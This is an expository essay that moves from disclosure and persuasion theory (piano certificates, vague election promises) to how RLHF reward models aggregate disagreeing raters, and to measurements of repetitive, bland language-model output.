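The dealer has to commit to the certificates before he sees the grades. If he could see each grade before deciding whether to show it, he would certainly show a grade of 1. Buyers would then assume that any piano whose grade he hid was worse than that, so he would want to show a 0.99 too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this *unraveling*. Buyers would end up learning every grade, and sales would fall from 55% to 50%.

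People sometimes keep quiet about things they could easily prove. Defendants decline to testify, and some politicians don't publish their tax returns. Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, offer an explanation that applies when speakers don't know what their audience wants. A politician might not know whether voters would prefer a high income, which suggests success, or a low one, which would excuse the small amount of tax he is known to have paid.

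Doubt about the audience's taste stops the unraveling only if speakers also dislike risk. Doubt alone isn't enough because, as Bond and Zeng explain in a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, we can still rank speakers by how much they expect to gain from disclosure, and the argument works down that ranking as before.

Suppose a firm with very volatile earnings is selling shares to an investor who may love volatility or hate it. If the firm reveals its volatility, the first kind of investor pays 10 and the second pays 2. For a firm with very steady earnings, the prices are reversed. If both firms stay silent and investors think each is equally likely, either kind of investor pays 6. The average price is the same as with disclosure, but the risk is gone, so a cautious firm says nothing.

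In Bond and Zeng's model, only firms with moderate volatility disclose, because disclosure is less risky for them. When firms don't know the audience's preferences, the audience therefore hears the moderate facts and not the extreme ones, even though no firm has toned down what it discloses.

Bond and Zeng cite findings that the top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings, and that the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings tend not to display them. I doubt that this is good evidence for their explanation, because almost everyone prefers a highly ranked school and a clean kitchen. A famous school may not need to advertise.

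### Speakers without probabilities

The dealer's cutoff came from a definite probability distribution over buyers' thresholds. A speaker who has no such distribution can try to limit his *regret*, the difference between what he would have achieved if he had known the judge and what he actually achieves. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

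If the speaker knows only that every judge prefers higher quality, he can limit his regret to $1/e$, or about 37 percentage points, by choosing the cutoff at random. This holds for any number of quality levels. For each piano, the dealer draws a cutoff $y$ between 0 and 0.63, with probability density $1/(1-y)$, and tells the buyer the cutoff and whether the piano is above it.

Suppose a buyer will accept an "above" certificate only if the cutoff is at least $x$. A dealer who knew this would always use $x$ and sell a share $1-x$ of his pianos. If he instead draws the cutoff $y$ at random, a share $1-y$ of his pianos are above it, which cancels the density $1/(1-y)$. Adding up over the cutoffs from $x$ to 0.63 gives expected sales of $0.63 - x$. The regret is the difference between $1-x$ and $0.63-x$, which is 0.37 for every $x$ up to 0.63. A buyer with a higher $x$ won't buy, but the regret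 is then below 0.37, because even a dealer who knew her threshold would have sold her less than 37% of his pianos.

This protection costs the dealer some sales if his original beliefs were right.

| What the dealer discloses | Average sales if thresholds follow the triangle | Largest possible regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Every grade | 50% | 50 |
| Nothing | 50% | 100 |
| Exact grades below 0.23, "sound" above | **55%** | 77 |
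| Whether the piano beats a random cutoff | 52% | **37** |

The policy that sells the most pianos on average does very badly if the buyer is slightly stricter than the pool's average of 0.61. A dealer who trusts his estimate of the market should still use that policy. One who has just moved to a new city might prefer the random cutoff, or might certify every grade, which is simpler and has a lower maximum regret than the fixed cutoff.

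A speaker who doesn't even know which facts the judge would welcome is much worse off. With two possible states of the world, he can limit his regret to 50 points. Babichenko and colleagues show that with a hundred states, his regret is at least 80 points in the worst case, and that it approaches 100 as the number of states grows. In their proof, most of the states put the judge off slightly, a few put her off completely, and one pleases her a great deal. If the speaker knew which was which, he would pool the pleasing state with the slightly off-putting ones and leave out the terrible ones. Because he doesn't know, he will almost always either include a terrible state or miss the good one.

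So an unknown threshold is a much smaller problem than unknown taste. Everyone prefers a better piano, but the student with the bold and careful examiners can't tell which features of her essay to emphasize and which to leave vague.

Even slight ignorance of the audience's preferences can occasionally ruin a persuasive plan. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) imagine a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified and who chooses her own referees. A long-term contract is worth 1 to her, a short-term contract 0.1, and a rejection 0. The recruiter rejects anyone he knows to be unqualified. If he is indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified candidate and breaks the tie in her favour, she can choose referees who reveal the truth and expect a payoff of 0.5. But if he prefers the short-term contract by even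 the smallest amount, no evidence will get her the long-term one, and she can expect less than 0.1.

The prosecutor is in a safer position. If he knows only that the judge's threshold is somewhere between 49% and 51%, he can prepare for 51% by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people, and he wins 58.8% of his cases instead of 60%. The candidate has no such margin, because she can't make the recruiter more than certain that she is qualified. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that cases like hers are rare, in the sense that almost any small change to the numbers removes the problem. So a speaker who is nearly sure of the judge's standard can usually get almost the full benefit of persuasion by revealing slightly more than he thinks necessary.

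### Vague election promises

Politicians are known for making vague promises to voters whose standards differ. The median voter theorem suggests that they should instead take a precise position at the median. In *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle asked what happens when candidates can also offer a lottery, a range of possible policies with a probability for each.

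Suppose a town is debating a rise in its monthly local tax. Among the voters, 40% want a rise of £2, 20% want £4 and 40% want £6. The incumbent promises £4, which beats any other precise promise. The challenger promises "a fair contribution", and voters think this is equally likely to mean £2 or £6.

If voters' dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal, a voter who wants £2 has a penalty of 4 under the incumbent. Under the challenger, the penalty is either 0 or 16, an average of 8. The same is true for voters who want £6, and those who want £4 also prefer the incumbent, so he wins every vote. If dissatisfaction instead grows with the square root of the distance, the first pound away from the ideal hurts most. The voter who wants £2 then has a penalty of 1.41 under the incumbent and an average of 1 under the challenger, and the challenger wins 80% of the vote.

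Both promises average £4, but the incumbent gives a middle answer and the challenger a vague one, so the winner depends on the voters' attitude to risk. Shepsle's theory requires enough voters who would rather gamble on a policy than have its average for certain. That is a demanding condition, since the evidence suggests that voters are, if anything, slightly averse to risk (Callander and Wilson, 2008). Other models don't need it. In Aragonès and Neeman's *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition* (1996), candidates may remain vague even though voters dislike vagueness.

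Researchers can't easily tell from real elections whether vagueness helps, because candidates are vague when they expect voters to tolerate it, and voters know more about candidates they already like. Tomz and Van Houweling therefore ran an experiment with 1,001 American adults, reported in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009). Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. They then chose between a candidate at a single point and one whose position covered three neighbouring points, such as a candidate who wanted to increase services but didn't say how much. Half the participants saw candidates with party labels, and half saw candidates identified only by letters.

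| Position of the candidates | Share choosing the vague candidate, no party labels | Share choosing the vague candidate, party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precise candidate at the centre of the vague one's range | 32% | 50% |
| Voter halfway between the precise candidate and the centre of the vague one's range | 64% | 62% |
| Average over all positions | 50% | 50% |

The first row is closest to Shepsle's question because the candidates differ only in precision. Without party labels, voters preferred the precise candidate by two to one, which gives little sign that they like risk. Tomz and Van Houweling warn that participants may have taken the description of the vague candidate as a criticism when nothing else separated the two. The vague candidate did better when the two took positions on opposite sides of the voter's, and overall, vagueness did not reduce a candidate's support.

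As the theory predicts, people who said they preferred to avoid risks were 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate when there were no party labels. But risk can't be the whole explanation. When the precise candidate held the voter's exact position, choosing the vague one could only risk a worse match, yet 25% of participants chose the vague candidate. Some of these choices were probably mistakes, and some voters may regard a vague candidate as more flexible.

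Party labels give candidates another reason to be vague. Tomz and Van Houweling asked participants to guess where a vague candidate really stood. People placed vague candidates from their own party about a third of a point closer to themselves than the centre of the range, while their guesses about the other party's candidates were roughly unbiased. A candidate can therefore please her own supporters by letting each of them fill in the details, without alarming her opponents. When the experiment replaced a precise candidate with a vague one in the same place, the candidate gained about 5 percentage points among her own party's voters and nothing among the other party's. Voters can favour a vague candidate without liking risk if they are optimistic about what her promises mean.

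This kind of vagueness is common in practice. Tomz and Van Houweling examined 429 statements about future tax policy from the American presidential and vice-presidential debates of 2007 and 2008. Just under half specified a single point on a seven-point scale, and 41% covered three points.

Voters' responses depend on how a candidate is vague, though. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, repeated the main comparison with 1,593 German voters and found the same indifference, with 49.5% choosing the party that covered a range. But when the voters read a description of a party that had avoided taking positions during the campaign, only 25% chose it over a precise one, compared with 40% when a similar description gave a range of three points. In the United States, Simas, in *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, found that Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare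 before the 2020 election gave her little or no advantage over two of her main Democratic rivals and made some participants less favourable to her.

Tiemann's voters may have disliked not knowing what the party would do, or disliked that it dodged questions, and the experiment can't separate the two. Voters in the earlier comparisons knew the limits of what they might get, as the piano buyers do when they see the word "sound". Voters had much less to go on when a party avoided the subject.

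## How many people's ratings become one score for a language model

A company training a language model can pay people to judge the model's answers. These people disagree, but the usual training method still gives each answer a single score. Combining their judgments is like holding an election, and the company often hasn't thought about which voting rule it is using.

### The steps of training

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a large collection of writing. Developers then adjust it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which all the leading labs use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

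First, raters read a question with two possible answers and pick the better one. The records of their choices are the *preference data*. Next, developers use these data to train a reward model. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores, or rewards $r$, of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma(r(y)-r(z)), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

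If two answers have equal rewards, a rater is 50% likely to prefer either one. With a reward gap of 1, the probability that the rater prefers the higher-reward answer is 73%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

The formula has one set of rewards for everyone, so it treats disagreement as noise. A reward gap of 1 between two answers could mean that every rater slightly prefers the first but sometimes picks the second, or that 73% of raters always pick the first and the rest always pick the second.

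Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the model on the preference data without a separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this shortcut favours answers in the same order as training with a reward model.

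### Why the reward model follows the Borda rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model ranks answers by the Borda rule if it is trained on unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any reward. Under this rule, an answer's score $B(y)$ is the probability that a random rater prefers it to an answer drawn at random from those in the comparisons.

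The proof is short. Training minimizes a loss that is high when the reward model gives a low probability to choices that raters often make:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

Here $P(y \succ z)$ is the actual share of raters who prefer $y$, and the average runs over the pairs that raters compare. At the minimum, a tiny change in the reward of any one answer makes no difference to the loss, so the slope is zero. Halpern and colleagues work out the slope and obtain

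$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = B(y)$$

So the fitted rewards predict the right overall win rate for every answer, even if they get particular pairs wrong. The left-hand side depends on $y$ only through its reward, and it rises when that reward rises, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

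Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader, who score summaries of different lengths.

| Type of reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | **1.33** | 1 | **1.33** |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, but two of the three types of reader prefer it to the short one, and two prefer it to the long one. If readers always choose the summary they like better, the medium summary has the highest Borda score and so gets the highest reward.

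Shirali and colleagues assume that readers choose less reliably, with each type following the Bradley-Terry formula for its own scores. The medium summary still wins, but only narrowly. Readers who want long summaries now choose long over medium 95% of the time, while those who slightly prefer medium choose it over long only 73% of the time. Because these choices partly reflect how strongly people feel, the medium summary's share against each rival falls from 67% to 50.3%.

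### When the ranking matches the expected score

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score is an average percentile when raters always choose the answer they like better. Each rater's score for an answer affects the Borda score only through the share of the other answers that the rater places below it. The expected score instead averages the raters' scores directly.

The two rankings agree if percentiles rise linearly with scores. Under mild conditions, they also agree if raters' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer, so that no answer is more divisive than another. But a daring answer is usually more divisive than a compromise.

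Suppose each rater's scores for the possible answers follow a bell curve, and we measure them in standard deviations from that rater's average. Everyone gives a solid answer +1, while half the raters give a daring one +3 and the other half give it −0.8. The daring answer has the higher average score, 1.1 against 1. If we average percentiles instead, the solid answer ranks higher. It is at the 84th percentile for everyone, while the daring one is at the 99.9th for half the raters and the 21st for the rest, an average of about 61.

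When scores follow a bell curve, percentiles rise more and more slowly above the middle, so the curve that converts scores to percentiles is concave in its upper half. By Jensen's inequality, the reward model therefore favours a middle answer over a divisive one, even when the raters' own scores don't. Among poor answers the effect reverses, and a divisive answer beats one that everyone dislikes, but training is mostly a search for good answers.

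The comparisons may not contain the information needed to do better. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for American college applicants that learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose including this information makes an answer worth 1 point less to 80% of customers and 50 points more to the other 20%. The average value then rises by 9.2 points. If the gain for the 20% were only 2 points, the average would fall by 0.4. If customers always choose the answer they prefer, the vote is 80 to 20 against the information in both cases.

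No training method can distinguish these cases using only the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving less weight to extreme scores can be a safeguard, since a small group with extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

Asking each rater more questions helps, but only up to a point. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the mix of tastes if those tastes have a fairly simple structure. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that repeating the same comparison a fixed number of times isn't always enough to tell which of two options has the higher average score, because two populations can give identical results even though their average scores put the options in opposite orders. Such populations have to be closer to a tie as the number of repetitions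 grows.

### What the theorem leaves out

Even with unlimited data, the Borda score depends on which answers raters compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two answers are equally common in the comparisons and a third is rare. Raising the third answer's share from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher, even though the raters' preferences stay the same.

This matters because the answers usually come from a language model, which may phrase one idea in dozens of ways. These near-copies can change the result, as the lawn without benches did in the residents' vote. Halpern and colleagues report a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, though someone still has to decide how to measure resemblance.

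A real reward model also can't set each reward separately. It scores every answer with the same internal settings, so correcting one reward changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that add up weighted features of an answer, and proves that the usual training can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The Borda rule would never do this. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

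### Majority votes before training

Developers sometimes have several raters judge the same pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this makes the reward model follow a different voting rule, the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows the difference with an example. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

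| Colour | Borda points | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Red | **7** | 1 |
| Blue | 6 | **2** |
| Green | 2 | 0 |

If the data include every person's choices, red gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last. If developers keep only the majority's choices, blue does, even though two of the five people rank it last.

Majority labels therefore weaken the pull towards broadly acceptable answers, but they don't remove it. The medium-length summary beats both its rivals by two types to one, so it wins under either rule. Majority labels also record a 3–2 vote the same way as a 5–0 vote, so the reward model may treat a narrow preference as a unanimous one.

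The same loss of detail occurs if only one person judges each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majority preferences in this case, but the "majority" for each pair is just one person's choice.

### How much people lose on average

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much is lost by learning from comparisons. Its measure, *distortion*, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average score a language model could achieve to the average score it does achieve. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what was possible.

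In their model, scores run from 0 to 1, and each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference between the two scores multiplied by a number $\eta$. The higher $\eta$ is, the more reliably raters choose the answer they like better. (Gölz and colleagues call this number $\beta$, but here $\beta$ will stand for something else.)

Some loss is unavoidable. Let $\eta$ be 5, and suppose 20% of raters score a distinctive answer 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 80% score the distinctive answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. The distinctive answer averages 0.2, and the others average 0.08. The first group chooses the distinctive answer 99% of the time, and the second group chooses it 38% of the time because they only slightly prefer the others. It therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons. If the numbers are adjusted slightly, both answers in every comparison are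 equally likely to win, and no method that gets one comparison from each rater can find the best answer.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of any such method is at least about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, instead of giving each answer its own reward. The distortion of RLHF is at least about $\eta$, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the distortion grow exponentially.

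For example, let $\eta$ be 10 and consider three answers. Nearly all raters score an excellent answer 1, a decent one 0.1 and a bad one 0. Three raters in 10,000 score the bad answer 1 and the other two answers 0. Almost every comparison includes the excellent answer, which nearly always wins. The decent answer beats it 0.027% of the time, and the bad answer beats it 0.035% of the time because of those few raters. The bad answer therefore gets a higher reward than the decent one.

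This does harm only if the language model can't switch to the excellent answer. That can happen if it hardly ever gives that answer to begin with and the penalty stops it from changing enough. Of the other two answers, it then produces the bad one, whose average score is over 300 times lower.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) attribute the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the model tends to give. They study a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a typical case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\eta$ times a measure of the mismatch. Without a mismatch, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. In their plain-language summary, they conclude that RLHF doesn't usually fail just because users differ.

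The two papers, which share an author, are compatible. Gölz and colleagues had left open what happens when the two sets of answers match, and the later paper largely settles this. Developers should therefore collect comparisons of the kinds of answers their model gives. The guarantee is still weak, since even the best method may achieve only a fifth of the possible average when $\eta$ is 10.

Actual losses can be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison from each person used in training. The simulation assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee. Nash learning, which served everyone the same mixture, had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served of six overlapping groups. A method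 that could serve different groups different mixtures reduced this to 1.08. The study didn't test RLHF, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the possible answers to a question.

### How a small preference becomes near-certainty

The reward model only ranks and scores answers. The language model's answers become more alike when developers train it to produce answers that score highly. The standard training method maximizes the average reward minus $1/\beta$ times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for moving.

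At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This means that $r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ must be the same for every answer, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is its probability after training. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and one has a reward 1 higher. With $\beta = 5$, the odds in its favour become $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. The Bradley-Terry formula assigns a gap of 1 when one answer wins 73% of comparisons, so the answer that 27% of raters preferred now appears less than 1% of the time.

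| Share of raters preferring the first answer | How often the model gives it, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 99.97% |
| 73% | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

With $\beta = 1$, the model gives each of the two answers as often as raters prefer it. With a larger $\beta$, it gives the more popular answer more often than raters prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a bias built into the method, and uses the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear.

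Whether this is a fault depends on why raters preferred one answer, which the formula doesn't take into account. If one answer is correct and the other is wrong, a model that gives the correct one 99% of the time is doing well. If the raters simply differ in taste, a quarter of users almost never get the answer they would have chosen.

If readers always choose the summary they like better, the medium summary wins two-thirds of its comparisons. Starting from equal probabilities and with $\beta = 5$, the trained model then writes a medium summary 94% of the time. If the rewards were the readers' true average scores, it would do so only 9% of the time. With the less reliable readers, it does so 35% of the time, because the reward model barely prefers the medium summary.

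The second step would produce just as much sameness if a daring answer had the highest reward. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to write any of ten stories, and the one about a lighthouse keeper has a reward 1 higher than the rest. With $\beta = 5$, the model will write that story about 94% of the time after the second step, however strange the story is. Nash learning doesn't necessarily prevent this. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, a model trained with Nash learning always gives that answer unless there is a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

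The starting probabilities also matter, because training multiplies them by a factor that depends on the reward. If the model initially gives an unusual answer once in a thousand times and an ordinary one the rest of the time, a reward 1 point higher raises the unusual answer's share to about 13%. The model will still usually give the ordinary answer, although 73% of raters would prefer the unusual one.

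## What measurements say about why language models give bland answers

In theory, training on many people's ratings can push a language model towards middle answers and then make it repeat them. Researchers have measured the repetition in detail. They know much less about middle and vague answers, and they still disagree about the causes.

### Sameness within and between models

In 2022 a writer called Janus described how trained models keep returning to the same few answers, a problem now known as *mode collapse*. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested for it with 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists.

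On this measure, identical texts have a similarity of 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

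Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will always look more alike than answers about different things. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor calling time a river and another calling it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the team sorted answers into ideas. Jiang and colleagues reported that about 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. The answers are repetitive, but much of their similarity comes from answering the same question.

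The two papers also report different results for the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues found two groups of answers, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of those answers and found that 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The answers were therefore more repetitive than the two-group description suggests, although time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

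Neither paper shows that people would do better, and writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids similarity scores by asking for single words. The October version gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. For the tree request, 95% of the answers were "oak". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the request was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

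For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples of each category around 2004. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of the students' first answers.

| Answer | Students' first answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, for a tree | 31% | 95% |
| Orange, for a fruit | 14% | 0.4% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 11% | 0.2% |
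| Doctor, for an occupation | 33% | 32% |
| United States, for a country | 66% | 0.2% |

The last row is an exception because the students named their own country. The comparison is rough, since the students were writing long lists and the models gave one word. But the gap remains if we count only each model's most common answer, once per model, so counting each model eight times doesn't explain it.

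The census shows that models can be very repetitive without taking a middle position. For example, "oak" isn't a compromise between people who want "birch" and people who want "willow". "Serendipity" is an uncommon word, ranking 113th by how often people use it among the 122 words the models picked.

### Neutral essays and hedged answers

The clearest evidence on neutral answers comes from a user study of writing with a model's help. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer.

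A neutral essay may give a middle answer, such as that a policy's costs and benefits balance, or a vague one that leaves the writer's view unclear. Heavy users may also differ from other writers, because someone without a firm view is probably more willing to let a program write the essay.

A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues asked models to revise essays that people had written by 2021, before language models were in wide use. The models changed the meaning substantially, even when the instructions allowed only grammar corrections. This shows that the models themselves alter what a writer says, though not necessarily by moving it toward the middle.

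*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also reports that users were satisfied with their essays even though they noticed a loss of voice and creativity. If the people who rate answers for AI companies react the same way, they will reward writing they find less personal.

Reward models seem to discourage hedging, which is one kind of vagueness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions with known answers. Each answer was either stated directly or began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was direct. When the correct answer included the hedge, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

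A language model trained with these scores should learn to sound sure of its facts. The result is less informative about questions such as whether a city should ban cars, where a neutral answer can also sound confident. It also doesn't show whether raters would penalize a model for listing both sides.

Even a single rater may not have a settled view of neutral answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe someone who scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 out of 100 one time and 54 the other. The reply could look balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind that day.

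Developers may also want neutral answers for their own reasons. They can instruct a model to stay out of political arguments regardless of what raters prefer, and you can't tell from the finished model's answers whether this instruction or the raters' preferences made them neutral.

### What reward models do when raters disagree

If averaging over different tastes makes models bland, raters must have different tastes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two preference datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better, with at least one feeling strongly, on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

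The team read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed. The most common reason was length, which contributed to about 40% of the disagreements. Other reasons were layout, ambiguous requests, and literary taste. Errors in an answer contributed in 14% of cases in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers inferred these reasons from the answers without asking the raters, but their findings suggest that most disagreement isn't due to carelessness.

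Next, the team checked whether reward models could distinguish disputed pairs from easy ones. They trained one model to predict the raters' combined score for each answer, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| How the raters saw the two answers | Average gap between the predicted ratings |
|---|---|
| They agreed on the better one | 1.57 |
| Most called it a tie | 0.86 |
| They disagreed | 1.22 |
| They disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

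When the raters strongly disagreed, the reward model still scored one answer clearly higher than the other. Other reward models did the same, including those trained on every individual judgment instead of a combined one. In theory, an even split between raters should produce equal rewards. But in practice a reward model predicts rewards from features it learned from other answers, and it apparently fails to predict from those features that raters will disagree.

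This is a good reason to expect that some users won't get the answers they prefer, but it isn't evidence that reward models favour compromise answers. A reward model that scores a long answer above a short one matches the taste of users who prefer long answers. A medium-length answer might score higher than either, as it did in the example with three types of reader, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

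Jiang and colleagues studied the same issue using 25 ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward model scores correlated less with the average human rating when raters disagreed, and also when the answers were of similar quality. The second drop is partly statistical, because any correlation tends to shrink when the very good and very bad answers are excluded. Still, if a reward model gives different scores to equally good answers, training on those scores will make a language model repeat one of them for no good reason.

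### Typicality bias

*Typicality bias*, the tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text to equally good unfamiliar text, would make a model repetitive even if every rater had the same taste.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, base the idea on older psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read. They write the reward of an answer as

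$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

plus some noise. Here $u(y)$ is how good the answer really is, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the model would have given it before this training, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If $\alpha$ is zero, raters don't care about typicality. If it is positive, they give extra credit for it.

Putting this reward into the formula for the trained model gives

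$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha\beta}\, e^{\beta u(y)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ again means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the starting model tells the first twice as often. Without typicality bias, training leaves the odds at 2 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 5$, the exponent is 3.85, and the odds become about 14 to 1. The raters never had to think the first joke was better. They only had to find it slightly more familiar.

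Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated the value 0.57 from preference data, using 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters had given both answers the same mark for correctness. They tested whether the more typical answer got a higher mark for overall helpfulness. It did, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model they used to measure typicality. Both figures are very unlikely to be due to chance.

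Two equally correct answers may still differ in clarity or organization, and a language model will often assign higher probability to the clearer, better-organized one. Raters who liked only the clarity would then appear to have a typicality bias. The estimate also uses the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the joke example only illustrates how the effect works.

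The test doesn't measure disagreement. The data could contain both a typicality bias and strong differences in taste, and each would make the trained model favour a few answers.

### Sameness before preference training

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, which is called *instruction tuning*, before they train it on preference data. A base model has had neither kind of training. A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage, so researchers can see when its answers become repetitive.

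Parikh sent the one-word requests to three such series of models and recorded how often each gave the most common answer among the 105 models in the census.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

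In all three models, the largest change came with instruction tuning. Preference training raised the figure by 4 to 6 points in two models and lowered it by 3 in the other. Some of the change from instruction tuning is the model learning to answer the question, since a base model may continue the text in some other direction. To avoid this problem, Parikh looked at the probabilities the base models gave to each category's most popular answers. The base models already ranked the census winner first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

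The preference data, by contrast, did not make the word "serendipity" popular in the larger OLMo model. The base model never picked it in 199 valid tries. After instruction tuning, the model picked it 14% of the time, but this fell to 7% after preference training and 2% after the last stage.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion with longer answers. Most of the similarity was already present after instruction tuning, and the later stages added little. Many of their similarity scores were only somewhat above 0.7, which is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, but the comparison between stages doesn't depend on what score counts as similar.

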